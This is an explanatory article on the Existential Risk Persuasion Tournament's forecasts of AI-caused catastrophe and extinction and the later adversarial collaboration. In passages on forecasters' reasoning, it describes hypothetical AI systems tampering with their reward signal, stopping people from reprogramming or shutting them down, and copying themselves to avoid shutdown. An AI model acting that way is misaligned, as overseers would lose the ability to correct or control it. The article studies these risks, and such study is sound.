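# The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's forecasts of AI-caused catastrophe and human extinction by 2100

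## How the tournament was run and what it asked

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the median (middle) forecast among superforecasters was a 2.13% chance that artificial intelligence would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 0.38% chance that it would cause human extinction by then. The median forecasts among AI experts were 12% and 3%. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within about two years.

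The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting and how to improve it, ran the tournament from June to October 2022 and reported the results in July 2023. The 169 participants also forecast the dangers from nuclear weapons, pandemics and other sources. "AI catastrophe" refers to the first of the two events above, the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and "AI extinction" refers to the second.

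### Why FRI ran it

The project began in the summer of 2021, when the economist Ezra Karger, now FRI's research director, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied forecasting for some forty years, applied for a grant. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, had recently published *The Precipice* (2020), which contains a table of his own estimates of the threats to humanity, and COVID-19 had made the threat of pandemics vivid. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview in which Karger recalled finding little else beyond a survey that people had filled in quickly at a conference and some scattered policy reports. Their definitions of AI risk ranged from people finding AI annoying to AI wiping out the species. Karger wanted reference forecasts, made on common definitions, that others could argue with and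 that researchers could track over the years, much as central banks track expectations of inflation.

The method came from earlier tournaments. Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services, paid five university teams to find better ways of forecasting world events. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, written by members of one team, the Good Judgment Project, gives a typical question: "Who will be inaugurated as President of Russia in 2012?" Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led that team, which won. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project picked the top 2% of its thousands of volunteers each year, named them superforecasters, and put them on teams together the following year.

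The superforecasters' record is real, but it comes from questions about events a year or two away. Karger noted that most evidence on good forecasting comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%. Very little research tests whether anyone can tell a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk, and when an event that rare doesn't happen, the outcome barely helps show whether 1% or 0.0001% was the better forecast. A good record on elections and gold prices also doesn't establish skill at forecasting a technology that has no precedent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall even on the XPT's own short-run questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025.

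In March 2022, before the tournament opened, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) described a second difficulty, a trade-off in choosing questions. Organisers can score short-run questions rigorously, but it is debatable how much the answers reveal about long-run risk. Questions about long-run risk itself are plainly relevant, but nobody can score them for decades. The XPT asked both kinds and tried to find another way to reward good work on the long-run questions.

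### Who took part

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, biological risk, nuclear war or climate change. Some of FRI's forum posts reverse the two figures, including one on the AI results by Rose Hadshar and FRI, but the table in that post lists 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so there must have been more than 80. The AI-expert medians come only from the people FRI classed as AI experts, 30 of whom answered the catastrophe question and 29 the extinction question.

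The organisers recruited experts by writing to people in academic laboratories, companies and think tanks and by asking their own contacts to pass the invitation on. They offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, for at least three hours' work a week. About 500 people applied. Two analysts judged each applicant's publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements. FRI aimed to make the number of experts on each subject roughly proportional to the number of questions about it, so it took more experts on AI than on climate change.

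Karger calls the experts a convenience sample of those willing to spend four months on such a project, and he does not claim that they represent experts in general. This selection could have biased the forecasts in either direction. The most alarmed experts may have preferred to spend those months reducing the risks, while three superforecasters told Karger they would not join because they thought the experts were wrong and the questions would be no fun.

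### What the AI questions asked

Every participant had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions, such as how much developers would spend on the largest AI training run by 2024. FRI spent about six months on the definitions.

For extinction, forecasters gave the probability that AI would wipe out humanity or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, with separate forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100. For catastrophe, they gave the probability that AI would cause the death of at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period, by the same dates. The forecasts are cumulative, so a forecast for 2100 includes events before 2050.

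With about eight billion people alive, the catastrophe threshold means some 800 million deaths, and the extinction threshold means that fewer than one person in a million survives. An AI-driven disaster that killed 99% of humanity would leave 80 million people alive, so it would count as a catastrophe but not as extinction. A disaster that killed 5% of humanity, or 400 million people, would count as neither.

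Both questions depend on what it means for AI to "cause" a death. FRI gave forecasters about three pages of definition. The teams' written explanations, which Hadshar quotes at length, describe scenarios ranging from human misuse and carelessness to machines pursuing their own aims. Some forecasters imagined an AI releasing an engineered pathogen, by accident or on purpose. Others imagined armed forces adopting AI for strategic planning and stumbling into nuclear war, or a military cyberweapon escaping its makers' control. In one scenario, an AI lowers the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, regardless of the effect on living things. The risk categories also overlap, as Karger pointed out, because progress in AI could raise the risk of biological or nuclear disaster. A forecaster who attributes an AI-assisted biological attack to AI will give a higher number than one who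 counts it as bioterrorism, even if they expect the same future.

The thresholds are based on deaths, so they leave out outcomes that many people who worry about AI regard as just as bad. If AI systems took permanent control of the world's governments, armies and economies but kept eight billion people alive in comfort, with no say in their own future, both questions would resolve as "no". They would also resolve as "no" if a permanent worldwide dictatorship that relied on AI came to power without mass killing. Readers of Hadshar's post asked why the tournament had left out such cases, and the reply was a guess that extinction and mass death are easier to define precisely.

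Ord's "existential catastrophe" is broader than extinction. He defines it as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", which also includes any collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. He estimates a 10% chance of such a catastrophe from AI that does not share human values, over a period that ends in 2120. Comparing this with the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction therefore exaggerates their disagreement by some unknown amount. If the XPT had asked about existential catastrophe, a forecaster who thought a peaceful loss of control was likely could have given a higher probability than for either extinction or catastrophe, because neither category includes that outcome.

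### The four stages

The tournament took place on an online platform, where participants mostly knew each other by username and exchanged written comments. At every stage they gave numerical forecasts and a written rationale for them.

Each participant first entered forecasts and reasons without seeing anyone else's, which gave FRI a record of what the two groups believed before participants had any contact with each other.

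In the second stage, superforecasters and experts worked in separate teams. The expert teams mixed fields, so an AI specialist might discuss AI with people who study pathogens or nuclear weapons. Team members read each other's forecasts and rationales, argued, and revised their own forecasts if they saw reason to. Some also took on further questions.

FRI then merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts encountered each other's arguments directly. Because this stage followed the single-group discussions, researchers can distinguish what participants learned from their own group from what they learned from the other. Everyone could again revise their forecasts.

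In the last stage, each team read the other teams' forecasts and updated its own if they contained anything new. The teams also wrote collective rationales that summarised the main arguments for higher and lower numbers, including arguments that most of the team rejected. Participants wrote more than five million words in total. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

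### Paying for answers nobody can check

FRI could pay for accuracy on the short-run questions. It put part of its grant in escrow for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, and used a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people expect to do best by reporting what they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A person who believes an event has a 70% chance and reports p expects a penalty of 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which is smallest when p is 0.7.

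Rewarding accuracy does not work for forecasts about 2100, partly because of the delay. Karger doubted that the prospect of $10 for a correct forecast of 2100 would make anyone care. Even a forecaster who could wait would gain little from being precise about rare events. If AI does not cause extinction by 2100, a forecast of 3% receives a Brier penalty of 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.38% receives one of about 0.00001. The first forecast is almost eight times the second, but the difference in penalty is less than a thousandth of the penalty for a confident wrong answer.

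FRI therefore paid for two other things. One was persuasion. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. Karger and Tetlock wanted good explanations because officials seldom act on a bare probability from a group of strangers. The votes measured only what teammates found useful, which could include mistaken arguments.

The other was reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. On each long-run risk question, participants gave their own estimate and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts in the field would each say. FRI could check those two predictions as soon as the forecasts were in.

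In an invented example, Ana estimates a 10% chance of AI-caused human extinction by 2100. She predicts that the median superforecaster will say 1% and the median AI expert 4%. The medians turn out to be 0.5% and 3%, so she misses by half a percentage point and one point. Ben's own estimate is 0.01%, but he predicts both medians exactly. A simple rule that rewards accurate predictions of the medians would give Ben the full reward and Ana somewhat less, regardless of their own estimates, which differ by a factor of 1,000.

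Hadshar lists it as a strength of the XPT that forecasters had an incentive to be accurate even on long-run questions. But FRI's report relies mainly on participants' own estimates for its headline figures, and Karger describes those estimates as unincentivised. The money rewarded participants' predictions about other people, so it could improve their own estimates only indirectly, by making them think harder about the question.

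The argument for expecting that indirect benefit comes from game theory. Karger and colleagues imagine two teams of highly accurate forecasters, each paid to predict the other's median. If everyone on one team studies the question carefully and reports an honest best guess, the other team can best predict their answer by studying the question carefully too. Honest effort is then an equilibrium, a state in which nobody can earn more by changing strategy alone. But both teams could also reach an equilibrium by settling on an obvious round number without doing the work, so the organisers need rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical.

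Some experimental evidence supports paying people to predict what superforecasters would say. Karger and his collaborators divided 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups and gave them short-run questions with checkable answers. One group simply gave its opinion, another earned money for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, and the third earned money for predicting superforecasters' answers. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the unpaid one. But superforecasters were already known to be usually right on such questions, and nobody knows whether they are usually right about the year 2100.

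The method can reward participants for knowing the superforecasters' opinion even when that opinion is wrong. If the superforecasters all make the same mistake about AI, a participant who knows what they believe is fully rewarded, and one who recognizes the mistake gains nothing from seeing it. Participants can also do well through familiarity rather than insight, because superforecasters are a fairly small social group who, as Hadshar notes, have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Karger and colleagues had advised treating such measures "warily, as imperfect proxies" for accuracy, and trusting them only as far as they prove their statistical worth.

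## What the two groups forecast, and their reasons

The medians below, which Hadshar reports, show the gap between superforecasters and AI experts at each of the three dates. The number of respondents is in brackets.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
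| AI extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

For 2100, the experts' median is about 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe (a gap of 9.9 percentage points) and 7.9 times for extinction (2.6 points). The ratios are much larger at earlier dates. For extinction by 2030, the experts' median is 200 times the superforecasters', although both are tiny. The experts also expected the risk of extinction to come sooner. Their median for 2050 is more than a third of their median for 2100, while the superforecasters' is less than a tenth.

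### AI compared with other threats

Participants also forecast the total risk from all causes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave 20% and 6%. These totals include nuclear war, pandemics and all other causes, though people often misquote them as forecasts about AI. The expert totals come from specialists in several fields.

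Superforecasters put the chance of nuclear weapons causing a catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their forecast for AI. They put the chance of nuclear weapons causing extinction by then at 0.074%, about a fifth of their forecast for AI. They apparently found it much easier to imagine a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity than one that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

In percentage points, the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. But a reader of FRI's announcement quotes an expert median of 0.55% for nuclear extinction, which is 7.4 times the superforecasters' figure and nearly the same ratio as for AI. FRI also found that participants who gave high forecasts for AI tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Part of the gap over AI therefore probably comes from a general difference in how readily people assign a sizeable probability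 to the end of the world.

Superforecasters still gave AI high priority despite their lower forecasts. In surveys before and after the tournament, FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share of each in both surveys. FRI also asked how they would divide $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything on these risks. Both groups again gave AI the most, except in the closing survey, when superforecasters put nuclear risk ahead of AI. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters saw AI as underfunded at the margin, even though they thought nuclear risk deserved more money overall.

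### What the medians hide

Forecasts varied far more within each group than between the two groups' medians. In the data FRI released, the highest superforecaster estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100 is about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one, and some forecasters entered exactly zero. All but two of the 29 AI experts gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty. One superforecaster initially gave a 21.9% chance of AI-caused extinction by 2030, while the group median was one in a million.

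The median doesn't reflect how extreme the highest and lowest forecasts are. Suppose five forecasters say 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.4%, 5% and 20%. The median is 0.4% and the mean is about 5%. If the last person moves to 90%, the median is still 0.4% but the mean rises to 19%. Someone who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right should act on the mean, which here is many times higher than the median. But a single careless entry can badly distort a mean, and the XPT had careless entries. One participant recalled people giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050.

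FRI put confidence intervals around its medians by bootstrapping. This means drawing many new samples from the forecasters, with some people counted more than once and others left out, and recording how much the median moves. The Unjournal (2024), which organises public evaluations of research, published reviews criticising the XPT report's statistics. According to *Deep Analysis*, an unverified comparison that the AI model Claude wrote for The Unjournal, the reviewers complained that the intervals did not capture the uncertainty properly, that FRI did not estimate how far forecasts depended on one another, that it performed no statistical inference, and that its ways of combining forecasts were inappropriate.

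The complaint about intervals is fair if readers take them as a range for the risk itself. The intervals show only how much the median might change with a different sample of similar people, so 88 forecasters who share a mistake can produce a narrow interval around the wrong number. The intervals are even less reliable for forecasts made after the discussions began, because people who have read each other's comments for months do not give 88 independent opinions. The complaint about aggregation is weaker, because a median is a defensible choice for such scattered answers if readers also see the scatter.

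The reviewers also asked about dropouts. About half the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, leaving 39 experts and 72 superforecasters who finished. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the report, includes the dropouts' forecasts in the relevant analyses. That limits the distortion of the medians, but according to *Deep Analysis* the article contains no formal test for bias from the dropouts.

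### The arguments for low and high forecasts

Superforecasters mostly gave the low probabilities and AI experts the high ones, with a good deal of overlap. The XPT teams' written rationales give more detail than the probabilities do about the futures that forecasters had in mind. This detail matters because a probability can be accurate and still give little help with a decision. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) gives the example of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners forecast world demand for computing power but never asked whether mainframes, laptops or game consoles would supply it.

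The forecasts depended heavily on whether forecasters expected sufficiently advanced AI to exist by 2100. Those with low forecasts doubted that developers could build it by scaling (training larger models with more data and computing power) and thought at least one fundamental breakthrough was still missing. They also cited earlier predictions that had failed, including those of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. One team expected criminals, protesters and hostile states to slow AI down by poisoning its training data or sabotaging server farms. Those with high forecasts replied that recent progress had been faster than experts predicted. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, could do simple arithmetic that nobody had programmed into it, and they saw no sign of such gains stopping. Progress since 2022 has weakened the case against advanced AI arriving by 2100 more than any other argument for low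 forecasts.

The most common argument against extinction was that killing everyone would be logistically difficult. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes, so an AI would have to hunt down people who posed no threat to it. Another team compared these people to raccoons, which an AI would also have no reason to exterminate. Skeptics also argued that armies would fight back and that AI might speed up the development of vaccines as well as pathogens. The opposing forecasters listed pathogens, nuclear war, self-replicating nanomachines and attacks on supply chains as possible causes of extinction, and added that an advanced AI could invent weapons nobody has thought of.

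They also described how AI could kill remote populations without looking for them. Computers run best in the cold, so AI systems might cool the whole planet to suit their servers, making it uninhabitable for people. This answers the raccoon argument, because an AI that changes the climate needs no motive to pursue anyone. But the scenario requires an AI with power over the entire planet, which many forecasters who gave low probabilities did not expect.

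However, the argument about remote populations explains little of the gap between the two groups. It applies to extinction but hardly at all to the death of a tenth of humanity, and the experts' median for that catastrophe was already 5.6 times the superforecasters'. For extinction, the ratio was only somewhat higher, at 7.9. Most of the disagreement must therefore come from steps that both outcomes share.

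Forecasters disagreed about whether an AI would have a motive to kill people. Some saw no reason for it to bear humans ill will, and thought it might prefer to control people as a resource or look for materials in space, where they are far more abundant. Others argued that an AI could have a motive without ill will if it tried to maximise a reward signal. One team wrote that, in most plausible scenarios, such an AI would find it easier to tamper with the signal than to do the work meant to earn it. People who noticed would want to reprogram it or switch it off. An AI able to foresee this could protect its reward only by stopping them, and stopping them for good might mean disempowering or killing them. The same team imagined the AI converting more and more matter into computers to store an ever larger reward. Even with abundant resources in space, it could use those on Earth as well.

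Whether developers would build such a system depends on how well they can prevent misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. The optimists pointed to growing research on AI safety and expected AI systems to help monitor each other. One team warned that forecasters tend to underestimate defences when they have no past cases to go on. The pessimists thought safety research was falling behind. One of their teams cited a tournament run by the company Hypermind, in which forecasters underestimated AI progress in 2022 on most benchmarks but overestimated it on the only one related to safety. The team acknowledged that this was a single data point. Pessimists also worried that companies would put profit first and that developers might get only a few attempts with a very powerful system.

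A misaligned AI would need some way to act on the world, and forecasters disagreed about whether people would provide one. One team argued that using AI to speed up decisions about nuclear weapons would add risk without any benefit, because missiles take so long to arrive. Another observed that armed forces are already looking for ways to respond faster to a suspected attack and might wrongly trust AI to make fewer mistakes. More generally, the optimists expected regulation and human supervision to arrive as the danger became clear, while the pessimists expected people to hand over control because it was efficient and convenient. A sudden jump in capability would make the pessimists' view more plausible, since laws take time to pass. Some forecasters thought an AI could cause such a jump by repeatedly redesigning itself.

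These disagreements multiply when a forecast depends on every step in a sequence happening. The XPT's question documents mentioned a forecast of this kind by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He gave a 65% chance that developers would be able to build sufficiently capable AI by 2070, 80% that they would have strong incentives to do so, 40% that aligned versions would be much harder to build than attractive but misaligned ones, and 65% that some deployed systems would then seek power in ways that caused enormous damage. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them gives the overall risk, about 14%. Someone who found every step plausible but half as likely as Carlsmith did would get 0.8%, a sixteenth of his estimate.

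### How much AI timelines explain

If the two groups disagreed mainly about when advanced AI will arrive, their forecasts should converge once both assume the same date. FRI tested this in its closing survey, which 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts answered, by asking for the probability of extinction if artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070. FRI defined AGI as either cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation.

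Among the people who took the survey, the median tournament forecasts of AI-caused extinction by 2100 had been 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for experts. Assuming AGI by 2070, they gave 1% and 6%. The ratio between the groups falls from about 9 to 6, but the gap grows from about 1.8 percentage points to 5. Superforecasters in the same survey put the chance of AGI by 2070 at only 13%, so they could still become much more confident that it will arrive by then. But even if they became certain, their extinction forecast would rise only to about 1%, half of what the experts already believed without that certainty.

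Timing mattered more in another version of the question, which assumed that world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in at least one year by 2070. The medians were then 1% and 3% for extinction by 2100, and 3% and 5% for extinction by 2200. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, guessed that about half the dispute over AI's impact this century came from disagreement about how powerful AI would become.

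These figures are all weak evidence. The 2% baseline comes from only 21 of the experts, so a few different answers could shift it noticeably. The tournament question also covered only extinction caused by AI, while the closing survey question was about "the probability of human extinction", with no further definition. The answers to the later question, 1% and 6%, equal the two groups' tournament medians for extinction from all causes. If participants took that question literally, the assumption of AGI may have changed their forecasts much less than the comparison suggests.

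### Whether the experts were a fair sample

About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters reported attending an effective altruism meetup. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. A critic can argue that the expert median reflects the views of this community more than knowledge of AI. The 42% covers experts in every field, so the share among the AI experts could differ.

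A reader of FRI's announcement suggested another source of bias. Joining a four-month forecasting tournament is normal for a superforecaster but odd for an academic, so the experts who signed up may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end the world. The reader proposed testing this with personality tests and a comparison group of academics from unrelated fields.

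People who have concluded that AI is dangerous have a reason to seek out others who agree, so their attendance at a meetup may result from that belief, and it doesn't make their forecasts wrong. The experts also didn't simply repeat the movement's best-known numbers. Their 0.55% forecast for nuclear extinction is more than five times the 0.1% that Ord, a prominent effective altruist, gave for existential catastrophe from nuclear war, a category that includes more than extinction.

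A wider sample of AI experts might well be less worried, but not necessarily better informed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, reports that many had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts, and that those who knew least about them were the least concerned. Perhaps the arguments persuade people who study them, or perhaps only worried people study them. A survey at one point in time can't separate these explanations.

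### Whether the wording produced the numbers

In a separate survey, FRI asked members of the public how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. When people answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they answered in odds, after seeing examples of very unlikely events, it was about 1 in 15 million (some accounts give 1 in 30 million). Since both the format and the examples changed, the experiment does not show which mattered more, but it raises the possibility that the experts' 3% is largely a product of asking for a percentage.

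An FRI employee, speaking personally, replied that the effect was probably smaller in the tournament, because most of the experts already had considered views on these risks and superforecasters are more used to probabilities than the public is. Both reasons are plausible, but neither shows how large the effect was. If a change of format lowered the experts' answers by a factor of only 1,000, their 3% would become 0.003%. The employee added that FRI had begun a project on forecasting low probabilities. FRI does not seem to have published the same comparison for AI experts since then.

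The Unjournal's reviewers raised a related worry about anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen. FRI showed participants earlier forecasts of AI risk, and a reader of Hadshar's post counted seven of them, four of which were exactly 5%. The reader suspected that these had pulled the experts towards similar figures. A participant who had put AI extinction at 22% suspected that the documents had instead lowered forecasts, because they presented estimates of around 10% as the alarmed position and few people wanted to look more extreme than that. The tournament had no comparison group that never saw the earlier forecasts, so its results can't show which effect was stronger.

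## Why months of argument did not close the gap

FRI had expected discussion to bring the forecasts together. But on the questions that initially divided participants most, such as AI-caused extinction by 2100, they disagreed almost as much at the end, according to FRI's Avital Morris. Karger and colleagues also report in their 2025 journal article that neither side "materially moved" the other's views. The gap between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% is therefore roughly the same as when the tournament began.

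The persistent gap is odd, because people who respect each other's judgement should treat each other's forecasts as evidence. Suppose a superforecaster at 0.4% averages in an expert's forecast of 3%, giving it only a tenth of the weight. The new forecast is 0.66%, almost two thirds higher. Superforecasters who stay at 0.4% and experts who stay at 3% are therefore giving each other's forecasts almost no weight.

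The economist Robert Aumann proved a stricter version of this in 1976. Two people who reason perfectly by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, cannot disagree if they started from the same prior (their probability before seeing any evidence) and their current probabilities are common knowledge between them. Real forecasters never meet these conditions exactly, but the theorem suggests possible reasons the participants still disagreed. They may never have properly understood each other's views, may have reasoned badly about them, or may have started from different priors.

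### Weak engagement

About half the experts dropped out, and those who stayed had been taking part for months by the time they could argue directly with superforecasters. One participant recalled that the organisers had required people to comment in the first team stage but no longer did so by this point. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, FRI's report on a follow-up study, quotes another participant, Damien Laird, who noticed fewer comments and chat messages as the tournament went on. A third doubted that written comment threads were adequate for such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls instead.

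Some participants also argued their side poorly. McCluskey, the superforecaster quoted earlier, thought in 2022 that people were underestimating AI, but he admitted that he was "unprepared to explain" why because he had spent so long on a forum where others agreed. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion, which also covered a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them.

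The Forecasting Research Institute found that few minds changed even among the most active participants. This is decent evidence that weak engagement was not the main reason the gap persisted, because if it were, the people who engaged most should have moved most. The evidence is not conclusive, since the people who write the most comments may be the most attached to their views.

According to *Deep Analysis*, the 2025 article concedes that participants were not necessarily anonymous after the first stage, and that this may have been a mistake, because people change their minds more easily in private and when they have no public position to defend. The article recommends trying more anonymity, whereas some participants had asked for closer personal contact.

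### Motivated reasoning or different priors

Karger and colleagues also argue that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially on questions where no outcome would soon prove them wrong. Two of their findings fit this explanation. Strong believers in AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated other people's long-range AI forecasts.

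An honest difference in priors would explain both findings just as well. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only when it outperforms people at almost everything, and expects that to happen around 2045, should forecast a fairly ordinary 2024 and a high risk by 2100. Worried people can easily overestimate how worried others are if most of their friends share the worry, or if they find an argument convincing and assume that others will too. XPT participants who predicted other people's answers most accurately tended to give the lowest estimates of AI risk, but that shows only that they understood the other forecasters better.

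The explanation also applies to both sides. A superforecaster whose 0.01% forecast for 2100 was far too low will not be embarrassed by the outcome any time soon. If participants did protect their beliefs in this way, that would help to explain why nobody changed their forecast, but it would not be evidence of which group was wrong.

People with different priors can keep disagreeing even when they accept the same evidence and reason about it correctly. If a new finding is twice as likely in a world heading for an AI disaster as in one that isn't, it doubles the odds of disaster under Bayes' rule. Someone who put the probability of disaster at 0.1% moves to 0.2%, and someone at 25% moves to 40%. Both have doubled their odds, but the gap between them has grown from about 25 percentage points to about 40. However, different priors about AI don't explain why the groups gave each other's judgement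 so little weight, unless the groups also disagreed about whose judgement to trust on this subject.

One way to tell honest disagreement from motivated reasoning is to have people commit in advance to what would change their minds, then see whether it does. FRI took the first step in its follow-up study.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, FRI brought together 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had given good reasons. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. FRI expected each of them to put the risk above 10%, and found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that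 paid for the study.

The study asked about "existential catastrophe", a broader category than extinction in the XPT. It included human extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", meaning a collapse that starts before 2100 and keeps either world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. If the population fell to 500,000 and never recovered, that would count as an existential catastrophe in this study but not as extinction in the XPT.

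FRI designed the eight-week project to address the complaints about the tournament. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views, then looked together for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would greatly change their estimates. Moderators ran most of the calls and stepped in when written discussions turned combative. The skeptics read a series of essays on why this century may be decisive for AI, and most attended question sessions with specialists, including one from Google DeepMind. The median skeptic put in 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

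The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but the skeptics' arguments probably caused little of this change. Three of the six said they lowered theirs because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. One had rethought how often other species died out after humans appeared, another now thought it more likely that AI would take over without causing an existential catastrophe, and the last gave no reason. Five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typo.

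As in the XPT, the difficulty of killing people in remote places explained little of the gap. When FRI asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were still 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the skeptics.

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four hypotheses about the cause of the disagreement. The first was poor engagement and misunderstanding, and they found moderate evidence against it. In a closing survey, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and each group's account of its opponents' case largely matched the opponents' own. One skeptic, writing from the concerned group's point of view, complained of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

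This is better evidence than the XPT provides, but it has limits. People can list an argument without understanding why others find it convincing. Three concerned participants were dissatisfied with the skeptics as a group, and some people on both sides thought that their opponents had misunderstood them. Morris had suggested a stricter check, the ideological Turing test, in which judges try to tell a believer's account of a position from an opponent's imitation. FRI had also picked people for holding opposed views, so the result doesn't show that the concerned group's arguments would fail with superforecasters in general. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement where 50 to 100 had not, but nobody has tried it.

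### What could change their minds by 2030

The next hypothesis was that the two sides expected different things over the next few years. If so, events by 2030 should show who was right and bring the forecasts together. But the XPT results hinted otherwise, because experts and superforecasters often agreed on short-run questions while disagreeing about extinction. Morris points out that if both sides expect the same events by 2030, seeing those events can't help anyone decide which side to believe about 2100.

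This time the participants helped to write the questions. They and the researchers produced about 250 ideas, and FRI turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Each participant spent ten minutes apiece on most of the questions and about an hour apiece on four of them. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high the risk of existential catastrophe would be if it happened. FRI then used their answers to calculate the implied risk if it did not happen.

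Take a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and finds a crux with a 20% chance of occurring. If it occurs, the participant's estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two possible estimates average to the current one:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%

The forecasts a participant would make after learning the answer have to average out to the current forecast. If they averaged to a lower figure, such as 20%, the participant would already expect to be less worried later, and should be less worried now. A question with these numbers is about as informative as the best one that a typical concerned participant found. It offers roughly 5% of the information that a perfect prediction of whether the catastrophe will happen would give. The typical skeptic's best question offered nearly 10%, but skeptics had much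 less uncertainty to resolve.

The same arithmetic limits how much skeptics can expect to change their minds. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% cannot, without contradiction, see more than a 10% chance of encountering evidence that would raise it to 1%, because a 10% chance of ending up at 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%. Confident forecasters must expect to stay close to their current forecasts, whether or not their confidence is justified.

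The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, all without human help. METR, then called ARC Evals, assesses whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. The table gives the group medians for this crux and four others.

| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
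|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent finding of dangerous autonomous capabilities | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 22.8% |
| | Skeptics | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | Concerned | 30% | 28% | 16.7% |
| | Skeptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32.4% |
| | Skeptics | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
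| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | Concerned | 5% | 2% | 23.8% |
| | Skeptics | 5% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers at war for at least a year | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% |
| | Skeptics | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |

Each figure is a separate median, often from a different person, so the rows don't average exactly to a group's overall forecast.

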